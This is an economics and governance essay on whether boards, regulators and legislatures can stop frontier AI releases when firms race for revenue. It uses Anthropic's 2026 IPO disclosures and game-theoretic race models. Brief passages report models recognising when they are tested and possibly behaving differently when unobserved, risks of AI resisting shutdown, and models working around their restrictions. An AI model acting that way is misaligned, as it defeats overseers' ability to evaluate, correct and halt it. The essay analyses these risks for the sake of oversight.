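# Whether human institutions keep control over powerful AI when economic incentives favour fast deployment

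## Who can stop a powerful AI system, and what each party stands to gain

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Several parties have a recognised right to stop or delay such a model. A chief executive can hold back a release, a board can overrule the chief executive, and a regulator or legislature can overrule both where the law provides for it. But the companies, their investors and many of their customers gain when a good model comes out early. Whether human institutions keep control over powerful AI therefore depends a good deal on whether these parties use their rights when doing so costs money.

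Suppose a company has just finished training a model. It is better at programming than its predecessor, several large customers have asked for it, and a rival will probably release something similar within weeks. The safety staff have noticed that the model sometimes recognises when it is being tested, and they want another two months to learn whether it behaves differently when it has no reason to think anyone is checking. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, quote the company's warning to investors about this problem, which says that models' awareness of evaluation "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Somebody has to decide whether to allow the two months, and the people who would lose from the delay are mostly not the people whom a mistake would hurt.

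### What institutional control consists of

Institutional control is the ability of people, acting through a company, court, regulator or legislature, to find out what an AI system can do and how its makers use it, decide whether that should continue, enforce the decision, and reverse course if things turn out badly. In the example, the safety staff have found something out, but the decision may belong to someone else. If the chief executive grants the two months, engineers must keep the model away from customers, and perhaps from the company's own employees. If the company releases the model and the worry proves justified, someone must be able to withdraw it. A failure at one step can make the others ineffective. For example, a board with the power to halt a release has no reason to use it if nobody tells the directors about the tests.

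Not all writers use "control" this way. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reserves the word for technical and operational measures that act before or while a system runs, and classes governance and review after the event as "oversight". It also quotes an older definition from the study of company boards, in which control is "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Institutional control is closer to that older sense. The paper's point that oversight needs control behind it to prevent harm holds under either definition, because an inspector who can only write reports prevents nothing unless somebody acts on them.

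People can exercise this control at four points: training, internal use, release and customer use. During training, a developer can halt a run or decline to start one, though outsiders seldom know that the run exists. Employees then use the model inside the company to work on code or research its successor, often before any customer has seen it. If a law applies only from release, the company alone decides what happens at this stage. Anthropic has told investors that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Release gets the most attention, and customers are already waiting for the model by then. After release, a developer cannot recall copies of a model it has published for download. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can still restrict or withdraw it, although by then businesses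 have arranged their work around it.

Technical control, unlike institutional control, concerns whether the system does what its operators intend and whether its safeguards hold. A company could be unwilling to withdraw a model that follows every instruction, or its board could be willing to act but have a model that works around its restrictions. Anthropic lists attempts to "resist shutdown" among the risks in its prospectus. Institutions need technical control to enforce an order to stop a system, but even good technical control does not tell them when to give that order.

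Economists have also modelled the distinction between formal and real authority. Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, while real authority is effective influence over the outcome. Suppose the board must approve each release, but management chooses which test results the directors see, sets the launch date and briefs them the evening before. The board has the formal authority, but management has most of the real authority. Constant board approval doesn't prove this by itself, since management may only bring forward proposals that deserve approval. Cases where the board and management disagreed are better evidence.

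People with no formal right can also hold real authority. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, in the Los Angeles Times, explains that buyers of Anthropic's public shares can never outvote its founders. But managers who pay staff partly in shares, and who may want to sell more of them, have reasons to care what those buyers think.

### Who gains from speed, and who from care

Anthropic's statements to investors show the developer's own interest in speed. Custom 
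usage, and with it revenue, follows new models, and the company describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development", as Wang and Soni report. On 12 September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Ten days later Anthropic released a new model, Opus 5.5. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* (2026), the company explained that the call concerned future models able to automate AI research entirely, not today's models. This explanation is consistent with the release, but it also means that the slowdown Amodei called for would not affect Anthropic's present sales.

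Shareholders gain from growth and can lose no more than they paid, which inclines them towards risk. They have also paid in advance for a great deal of growth. According to Dagens PS, the valuation that Anthropic's owners hoped for before the listing rested on a forecast of $190–200 billion in revenue for 2028. Employees who hold shares or options also gain from growth, but they are the first to see trouble, and those who work on safety have a professional stake in finding it. Suppliers have conflicting interests. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power, resell its models and compete with it, and Amazon and Google are also investors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). A pause at Anthropic could cost Amazon and Google money as investors but bring them customers as rivals.

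Customers want capable systems soon, but they also want them to work. Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can stop buying at any time. Governments want the growth, tax revenue and military advantage they expect from AI, and they answer to voters if something goes badly wrong. The public stands to gain from better medicine and cheaper services, but most people have no say in how much risk developers take.

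Delaying a useful AI system is not automatically the safe choice, because people lose its benefits in the meantime. Amodei lost his father to a disease that later became curable, and he spoke of this when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If AI can bring such cures forward, some patients will die because of unnecessary delays. How many depends on whether patients were waiting for the model or for clinical trials, and testing a programming model for two more months would probably cause few deaths.

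These interests largely coincide. No one wants a product that fails in use, or a disaster that destroys the company and its customers' trust. Anthropic told investors that it expects the market to reward reliable and secure systems. Lucas Wyland Walter, a software entrepreneur, argues similarly in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) that responsible development has commercial value because businesses need AI they can trust for important decisions. But Wang and Soni report that Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that the returns on its safety spending are unclear. By its own count, the company used about 6% of its AI research computing power for safety work in a sample week in July.

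A developer's interests differ from the public's when harm falls on outsiders. Economists call a cost or benefit of a decision an externality when it falls on people other than the decision-maker. An ordinary product failure hurts the developer through lost customers and lawsuits, but the developer would not bear the full cost of a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limit on insurance, telling investors in a passage quoted by CBS News that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. A company that weighed only its own profits and losses would therefore ignore part of the danger and take more risk than the public would want.

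The parties' interests also differ on timing. In a race, each developer gains by being earlier than its rivals, so caution puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage even if its managers value it. Walter, who argues that safety sells, adds that Anthropic "cannot afford to fall too far behind while taking a more cautious approach". The law allows caution but does not require any particular amount. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of the people whom the company's conduct affects. This duty does not rank those interests, so directors could defend either granting or refusing the safety staff's request.

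### The size of the sums

Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer, with about half of it coming in the third quarter. It reported a net loss of $104 billion for the same period, but about $94 billion of that was an accounting charge caused by a rise in the company's own valuation. Its operating result, a better measure of the business, went from a profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Usage-based sales made up 79% of revenue, so a customer who prefers a rival's newer model can move most of its spending almost at once.

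OpenAI is not a listed company, and its figures are unaudited. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter, according to an unnamed person whom Bloomberg cites in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts its operating loss for the quarter at $10.9 billion. OpenAI's revenue is not directly comparable with Anthropic's. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, according to the Russian-language article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Reports of OpenAI's annual recurring revenue conflict. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put it near $70 billion in late September, but OpenAI told investors that month that it was about $50 billion. The lower figure is more consistent with a $10 billion quarter, and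 EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives the same figure two months later.

Anthropic's promises to pay for computing power are much larger than its revenue, and the published totals differ because they count different things:

- About $450 billion covers cloud agreements over seven to ten years, most of them non-cancellable. The Wall Street Journal took the figure from a draft prospectus, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026) places it within a wider total of more than $600 billion.
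- At least $518 billion is Reuters' count of a decade's spending with six partners, in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. About 80% of it is non-cancellable or payable regardless of usage.
- Between $542 billion and $567 billion is Fortune's range, which UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) breaks down into $417 billion of agreements and $125–150 billion of reserved capacity.
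- Roughly $800 billion is the sum of the chip and capacity deals in the October filing, by the arithmetic in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). MarketWatch arrived at a similar "up to $807 billion", a figure that mixes commitments with merely potential spending, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cautions.

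Anthropic's own total, which came last, was $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion on 10 November. It covers purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic may not have to pay all of it. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the earlier total depends on termination rights or on conditions such as financing and regulatory approval. The total also leaves out $150–175 billion of possible payments under arrangements without fixed dollar amounts, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

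The payment dates matter more than the total in a decision about delay. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months to September 2027. At its third-quarter pace, it would take in about $68 billion in a year. Most of the payments fall due whether or not a new model is on sale: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," the company says in the draft quoted by CNA. Anthropic may also pay part of its lease costs to the chip company Broadcom in notes at 9% interest, rising to 13% if revenue misses agreed conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026).

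If a company delays a new model by two months, its older models keep selling, so it loses only the extra business the new model would have brought, plus any customers who leave for good. Stopping earlier, during training, may cost less. Serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and demand exceeded what the company could supply. Halting a training run would therefore free capacity that Anthropic could probably sell, making it cheaper, at least for a while, than holding back a finished model.

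Anthropic can also afford to wait. Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the prospectus on his blog thezvi, was struck by how little the company had spent: it had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still had about $131 billion. At the end of September it held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, and the share sale in November brought in about $79 billion more. The total is roughly three times the coming year's commitments, before counting any revenue. The company could easily afford a delay of two or even six months, but years of slow growth would be harder to afford because the payments rise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the amount due before the end of 2030 at $451.6 billion, which works out at about $117 billion a year after the first twelve months. OpenAI, whose operating loss is larger than its revenue, has less room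 to delay and depends more on the patience of new investors.

On the day of the listing, Amodei wrote that the money "only strengthens our resolve" and promised that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as a sign that the company would not slow down alone while others carried on. Both can be true if Anthropic would delay a particular model that looked unsafe but is reluctant to slow down generally. In either case, the cash reserve lets managers delay if they want to, but does not oblige them to.

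### Control kept, weakened or lost

People keep control of an AI system when those with the right to stop it learn of a danger in time, decide on the merits even when that is expensive, see their decision carried out, and can still change course afterwards. They can keep control without stopping the system every time. A board that gets a truthful account from the safety staff and releases the model anyway has still exercised control, perhaps unwisely. A stop is weak evidence of control if the company gave up nothing for safety, as when it postpones a launch because it lacks the chips to run the model. The cases that matter most are those in which decision-makers were warned of a danger and stood to lose money by acting on the warning.

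Control weakens when people still have the right to stop an AI system but can use it only late, briefly, or with the consent of those who profit from going ahead. For example, directors might receive test results after customers already have the model, or management might rewrite a safety threshold as a model approaches it. Control can recover, for instance if a new law gives outsiders access to what they could not see before.

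People have lost control of an AI system when no one can stop it in practice, even if a charter or statute gives someone the right to. The people with that right may no longer find out what is going on, developers may ignore their orders without consequence, or copies of the model may be beyond anyone's reach. One party may be able to stop a system when another can't. A chief executive's decision to halt a launch is little evidence that the board could have halted it, and even less that the public could. A legislature may still be able to block a release that a compliant board has approved.

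A right that nobody has ever used is the hardest to judge, because the public record does not show why it went unused. Its holders may have had no cause to use it, managers may have expected a refusal and never brought them the dangerous proposal, or everyone involved may know that the holders would not dare to use it.

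## Economic models of developers who compete on speed

People who have the right to stop an AI system may choose not to, because they would lose more than they would gain by stopping it. Economists study this problem with small mathematical models in which a developer compares its gain from going ahead with its expected loss. The models show what follows from stated assumptions, so a reader can see which assumption produces the danger, but they cannot predict what a particular company will do.

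In an invented example, a firm earns 10 from releasing an AI model early. The model has a 2% chance of failing badly and doing harm worth 2,000, of which the firm bears 5%, or 100, through lawsuits and lost customers. The firm's expected cost is 2% of 100, or 2, so it expects a net gain of 8 and releases the model. The expected cost to society is 2% of 2,000, or 40. Unless other people gain at least 30 from having the model early, the release does more harm than good.

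Now suppose that two months of tests would cost the firm 3 and cut the chance of failure to 0.2%. The tests would reduce the expected harm to society by 36 but the firm's own expected loss by only 1.8, so the firm skips them. It knows the odds but ignores the 95% of the damage that falls on others, which is an externality.

### How much caution would be right

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the same reasoning to a whole economy. In the model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be harmful. If the harm appears, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, so society learns by waiting. The best course is to adopt the technology gradually, starting in the sectors where it could do the least damage, and to speed up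 once a disaster looks unlikely.

In one numerical illustration, there is a 20% chance that the technology is harmful, the damage would be one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster. The faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because its potential damage grows along with its abilities, and because most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses little. The result reverses for sectors where the damage would be small compared with output.

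Private firms make the same calculation but count only the damage that falls on them, so they adopt too early. Sectors may also adopt the technology in the wrong order. For example, a social media company could profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy. The case for waiting depends on the assumption that society learns about the danger equally fast however many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that a little early use is worthwhile if people discover some dangers only through use.

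In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks when faster growth would justify a risk of human extinction. He imagines a planner who cares about everyone equally and can use AI to raise growth to 10% a year. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about six times a year's consumption. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the yearly risk of extinction, multiplied by six, is below the growth rate, so the limit is a risk of about 1.7% a year. The planner stops at once if the risk is 2% a year and carries on if it is 1%, though Jones says he made up both figures.

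How long the planner should keep using AI at a 1% annual risk of extinction depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, the planner uses AI for 40 years, makes people 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value falls faster, as many economists assume, the planner stops after four and a half years, accepting a total risk of about 4%.

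The prospect of longer lives raises the acceptable risk of extinction more than the prospect of wealth does. In a second version of the model, the planner faces a single gamble and, under the more cautious assumption about consumption, accepts a risk of up to 4.9%. If AI would also halve the death rate, the limit rises to 29%, because AI would then save lives as well as endanger them. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases, as Amodei does, could therefore accept a large risk without being indifferent to the public. But Jones's planner can only use AI or refuse it, and he notes that it may be better to wait until the risk can be lowered. The planner also takes account of every life lost, while a company's accounts leave those losses out. The model could therefore justify a society in taking a risk without showing that a company had chosen the right level of risk.

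### What a rival adds

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the team minds a rival's success, from 0 (it does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

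Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. Its payoff would then be about *s* − *d*, the chance that its own AI works. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by the value of a rival's success. Undercutting the leader pays when

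*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses full safety if *d* is at least as large as *e*. Otherwise it chooses safety *d*/*e*, the highest level that does not tempt the second team to undercut it. Going lower would add danger without helping the leader, which is already winning.

With a lead (*d*) of 0.2 and *e* = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If *e* is 0.5 instead, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. A leader that tried for safety of 0.6 at *e* = 0.5 would lose, because the second team's payoff would be 0.4 from undercutting and only 0.3 from standing aside. Disputes about how far American developers are ahead of Chinese ones are partly disputes about the size of *d*.

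With the same payoffs, a board that insists on safety can make its own team lose. Suppose there are two teams, *d* is 0.2 and *e* is 1, and the leader's board insists on full safety whatever happens. The second team wins by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, so the chance of disaster is about 20% instead of 80%, but the leader's payoff falls from 0.2 to zero. Directors who answer for the team's success therefore have a reason not to use their right, even though using it would make the world much safer.

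More rivals usually make the race more dangerous, and so does more knowledge of who is ahead. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster when *e* is 1 and chance sets each team's capability somewhere between 0 and 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
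| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

With more teams, the top two are likely to be closer together, so the leader can take fewer precautions without losing its lead. Knowledge of rivals' progress matters because a leader that sees a rival just behind has to cut safety to stay ahead, while a team that cannot tell whether the race is close gains little on average from cutting it. However, adding teams can reduce the danger when capabilities vary widely and each team knows only its own, because the weak teams take most of the risks and seldom win against many others.

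In evolutionary models, developers copy whichever strategy has earned the most rather than calculating the best one before each release, and the researcher watches which strategies spread. Han and colleagues (2019) used a model of this kind in *To regulate or not*, in which regulating the race helps under some conditions and does harm under others.

A simplified calculation shows how a rule requiring care can either hurt or help developers. The speeds come from a race game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), where a careful developer advances one step per round and a careless one advances a step and a half but runs a growing risk of a setback. Let *p* be the chance that carelessness ruins the winner's result. Two careless developers finish in two-thirds of the time, so they earn 1.5(1 − *p*) for every 1 that careful developers earn over the same period. If *p* is below one-third, they do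 better by being careless, and a rule requiring care delays something worth the risk. But a careless developer facing a careful one finishes sooner and takes the whole prize instead of half, so it gains from cutting corners until *p* reaches two-thirds. Between one-third and two-thirds, each developer is tempted to cut corners, but both would do better under a rule that prevented it. This calculation counts only the developers' losses. If outsiders were also harmed, regulation would be worth having at lower risks too.

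Falling behind may make developers more tempted to neglect safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a laboratory experiment chose the unsafe option more often when they were losing, and a small evolutionary model reproduced this behaviour.

### When rivals can respond

A team in the 2013 model chooses its level of safety once, whereas real developers can watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at every moment. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

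If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, full-speed racing cannot last, because a firm gains by holding back for a while even if its rival never slows down. In between, the firms may end up racing or pacing, which means that both slow to the speed at which safety knowledge advances. In the simplest version, the risk per unit of time is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. Racing is the only stable outcome when that risk is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and it stops being stable above (1 − *g*)*α*. Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of a firm's top speed, *α* is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, and *β* is how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

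The first boundary depends on what the firms gain by advancing together, when each firm's progress cancels part of the other's, and the second on what one firm gains by advancing alone. Between the boundaries, both firms would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down for a rival that keeps racing ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. A board or regulator could matter a great deal here, because a believable promise to slow down might be enough to change what the other firm does.

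Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until release, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival notices. They suggest that embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors with access like that of employees, could help rivals notice sooner. The 2013 model found that knowledge adds danger, but in that model knowing a rival's position only tells a team how close the race is. Firms that can respond to each other also use the knowledge to check that the other side is keeping its word. Openness about capabilities therefore looks more useful where developers have agreed to slow down, or might agree, than where they are only racing.

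*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three AI developers. In the model, each developer puts half of its computing power into making AI more capable. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates the engineering of AI models to AI that outdoes human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A common rule chosen to maximise the developers' joint payoff would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. Even without counting the public's losses, the developers would want to go that slowly if all of them could be held to it.

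Developers in Gan's model race for two main reasons. A catastrophe would destroy all three companies' prospects, so each counts only a third of the danger its speed adds. Each can also take a commercial prize from the others by arriving earlier. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. If one developer alone slowed to the pace of the common rule, its rivals would cut their research from 50% to 35% of computing power, and the risk would fall only to 57%.

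Gan presents these figures as a scenario, not as estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing developers choose the 50% he assumed. The model therefore cannot show that the real contest is this strong. When he starts from a 25% risk instead, the contest accounts on average for less than half of the gap between racing and the common rule. The more robust result is that restraint by one company achieves only part of what the common rule would.

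### How far the assumptions hold

In the 2013 model, the winner takes everything, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI both have large revenues today. Competition is weaker in Gan's model, where a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by only 2.5. Halving the contest's sensitivity to timing lowers the risk from 75% to 49%. When customers can switch easily, a lead is less durable, but a developer that releases late also loses customers immediately. If AI takes over much of AI research, a small lead could grow quickly, which would make the race more like the one in the 2013 model.

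The race model also assumes that safety work always slows developers down. Waiting two months for tests does slow them down, but work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also help it sell. The race is safer when teams gain less by skimping on safety. With two teams, *e* = 1 and known capabilities, doubling the range of possible capabilities from 1 to 2 makes skimping matter less and lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%. But developers may respond to more productive safety research by going faster. Gan finds that if safety research became a quarter more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at unchanged speed, but only to 66% once developers had sped up.

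Gan applies this reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026. It provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. If the audits led every developer to raise the share of its computing power used for safety work from 5% to 25%, the risk in the model would fall only to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would reduce it to 4%.

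The models disagree about whether a developer will hold back because a disaster would ruin it too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms slow down when the danger is great enough. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the catastrophe does not affect the decision to race, because it hurts every player whoever causes it. A developer that expects its rival to build the dangerous system anyway faces the same disaster whether it races or waits, so it decides based only on the prize. Fear of catastrophe therefore restrains a developer only if it believes that holding back would make the catastrophe less likely.

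### Liability, insurance and reputation

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition need not reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. For example, if courts made the invented firm from the beginning of this section pay for all the harm it caused, releasing the untested model would earn it 10 but cost it an expected 40. Testing first would cost 3 and reduce the expected bill to 4, leaving an expected profit of 3. The firm would therefore test the model before releasing it, which is also best for society if no one else gains much from having the model early.

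But a court cannot collect more than the firm owns. If the firm has 150, its expected cost from an untested release is 2% of 150, or 3, which leaves a profit of 7. Testing would leave 6.7, so the firm skips the tests, even though it is legally liable for the full 2,000. It would need about 167 at stake before testing became the more profitable choice. Liability therefore has more effect on a company with large reserves, such as Anthropic after its share sale, than on a start-up or a developer that is running out of money. For any company, harm beyond what it could pay does not affect the calculation.

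Compulsory insurance can extend liability beyond the firm's assets. An insurer covering the full 2,000 would have to charge at least 40 for the untested model but only 4 for the tested one, a difference many times the cost of the tests. This works only if the insurer can tell how good the tests are, because a fully insured firm saves nothing by testing if its premium stays the same. The insurer must also be able to pay claims, and Anthropic doubts that it could after a catastrophe.

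Reputation and customers' demand for reliability can encourage testing without a court. With the original 5% share of the harm, the firm would lose only 1.2 by testing, so it would test if customers paid 2 more for a tested model. But customers have to be able to tell a well-tested model from a badly tested one, and they pay mainly to avoid failures that would hurt them. A bank may pay extra for a model that makes fewer errors in its own software, but it has much less reason to pay for one that is harder to misuse against strangers. A damaged reputation can cost a company at most its future profits, so, like liability, it is a weaker deterrent when the harm is very large.

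A charge paid before any harm occurs does not depend on the firm having enough assets to cover the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a tax on using the technology equal to the expected damage that the firm would otherwise ignore. In the example, the tax would be 38 on the untested model and 3.8 on the tested one, and the firm would choose to test. The regulator would need to estimate the danger and how much the tests reduce it. A single tax rate for all sectors cannot correct the order in which sectors adopt the technology, so Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring it from the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

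A company that paid for all the danger it created would still want to beat its rivals. In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 33% when each developer counts the full danger its research poses to the three companies but still competes for the prize. Under a common rule, the risk is 6%. This calculation leaves out the public's losses, and a charge that also covered those would slow the developers further.

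## Arguments about why the right to decide may not bring control

Boards and regulators with the right to overrule a developer that skips safety tests often don't know the risks well, even when the developer does, because most of their information about the model comes from the developer. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled how whoever has the knowledge can end up making the decisions in practice, even when someone else has the right to make them.

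### Approving what one cannot check

In the model, a principal, such as a company's board, has the right to choose a project, and an agent, such as the company's management, helps to find one. The possible projects look alike until someone studies them, and at least one would turn out very badly, so neither side would pick one blindly. If the board has learned what the projects are worth, it picks the one it likes best. If only management has learned this, it proposes its own favourite, and the board approves because it expects to do better that way than by doing nothing.

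Suppose the board knows enough to choose in 30% of cases and management in 90%. The board then decides in 30% of cases, and management in effect decides in 90% of the remaining 70%, which is 63%. In the last 7%, nobody knows enough and nothing goes ahead. The board has formal authority over every decision but real authority over only 30% of them. If a regulator knew enough in only 10% of cases and a developer in 90%, the developer would in effect make 81% of the decisions.

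Aghion and Tirole find that principals check less when they supervise many agents or when a decision is urgent. They may also check less when several principals share the benefit of checking, since each can leave the work to the others. A regulator with a dozen developers to supervise, or a board that hears about a model a week before its launch, is therefore likely to approve much that it has not examined.

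Managers may also prefer a poorly informed board. In the model, an agent who expects to know enough in 90% of cases gains from helping the principal investigate only if the principal's choice would give the agent more than 90% of the benefit of the agent's own choice. A long delay would give managers whose bonuses depend on a launch much less than that, so they have a reason to keep the board's briefing short.

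In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Strine (2025) gives the example of Enron, an energy company whose directors did not ask enough questions. Enron claimed to have protected itself against losses through separate entities, but it had funded these almost entirely with its own shares, so the protection would weaken if the share price fell. Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, believes the directors would have seen the flaw if they had made management explain how the scheme would work. He wants directors to try out their company's AI systems themselves, and to set up a committee for the risks of the company's main business instead of leaving them to the audit committee.

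An ignorant board can still have reason to refuse a proposal. Suppose nine proposals in ten would bring the board a gain of 10 and the tenth a loss of 50. The average proposal is worth 4, so a board that cannot tell them apart approves them all. If the bad proposal would instead bring a loss of 200, the average is a loss of 11, and the board does better to refuse each proposal until management proves it is not the bad one. Aghion and Tirole make a similar point in a footnote, for evidence that the principal can verify. A rule that developers cannot release a model until they have produced such evidence could therefore give real authority even to a regulator that knows little. But a board that counts only the company's own losses may still find the average proposal attractive.

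Under closer supervision, agents work less hard to find good projects because they expect the principal to overrule them more often. Suppose the board doubles its chance of knowing enough, from 30% to 60%. Management's findings matter only when the board doesn't know enough, which is now 40% of cases instead of 70%. If management's effort falls in proportion, its chance of knowing enough drops from 90% to about 51%, and the chance that neither knows enough rises from 7% to 19%.

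Whether closer supervision benefits the board depends on how far its interests differ from management's. If the board's favourite project is worth 100 to it and management's favourite is worth only 50 to it, closer supervision raises the board's expected payoff from about 62 to 70, not counting the effort of extra checking. If management's favourite is instead worth 90 to the board, closer supervision lowers the payoff from about 87 to 79. The case for close supervision is therefore strongest where a developer would gain from a release that the board or regulator would reject if it understood the danger.

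Supervision also works better when both sides know in advance what counts as wrong. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with the policing of tax fraud and embezzlement, where more checking simply improves behaviour. A regulator that checks whether a developer ran a required test is much like a tax inspector. A regulator that tries to choose the developer's research projects is more likely to discourage useful work.

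Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring who has real authority by counting how often principals overrule agents, then correcting for proposals that agents never make because they expect a refusal. Their model would describe AI companies poorly if boards and regulators often changed developers' plans based on information they had gathered themselves.

### Knowing too late

Sometimes nobody, including the developer, has the information yet. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) described a "dilemma of control". While a technology is new, people can still change its course, but they don't know what its social effects will be. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

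Suppose a model would do harm worth 20 in its second year of use, and refusing to release it would cost 10. A regulator that knew about the harm would refuse. But the harm comes to light only after a year, when hospitals and banks have built their systems around the model and withdrawing it would cost 50. The regulator now knows about the harm but lets the model continue, because withdrawing it would cost more. A power to stop a model after release is thus weaker than a power to approve it beforehand, and it gets weaker as customers come to depend on the model.

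Collingridge did not think that better forecasts would solve the problem. He wanted people to favour decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that a mistake shows up quickly, does little damage and costs little to undo. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list his other remedies, which include:

- keeping several technical options available, so that nobody has to rely on one;
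- choosing designs that still perform acceptably when people make mistakes;
- managing how deeply a technology becomes entrenched;
- making experts less dogmatic;
- preferring many small units to a few large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure.

A developer can follow some of this advice by offering a new model to a few customers first, keeping the old one running and not publishing either for download. But frontier developers depend on large, expensive data centres, and Anthropic's long-term payment commitments make it harder for the company to change course. Having many small developers would leave society with more options, but in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, more rivals usually mean more danger.

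The Collingridge dilemma does not hold equally well for every technology. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) traces it to assumptions about time, knowledge and power, and questions all three. In AI, the assumption about time looks weakest. Developers release new models every few months, so a regulator that misses the chance to restrict one model may soon get another chance, with a year's experience of earlier models. The assumption about power is also doubtful, because a model is easiest to change during training, when the developer may be the only party that knows it exists.

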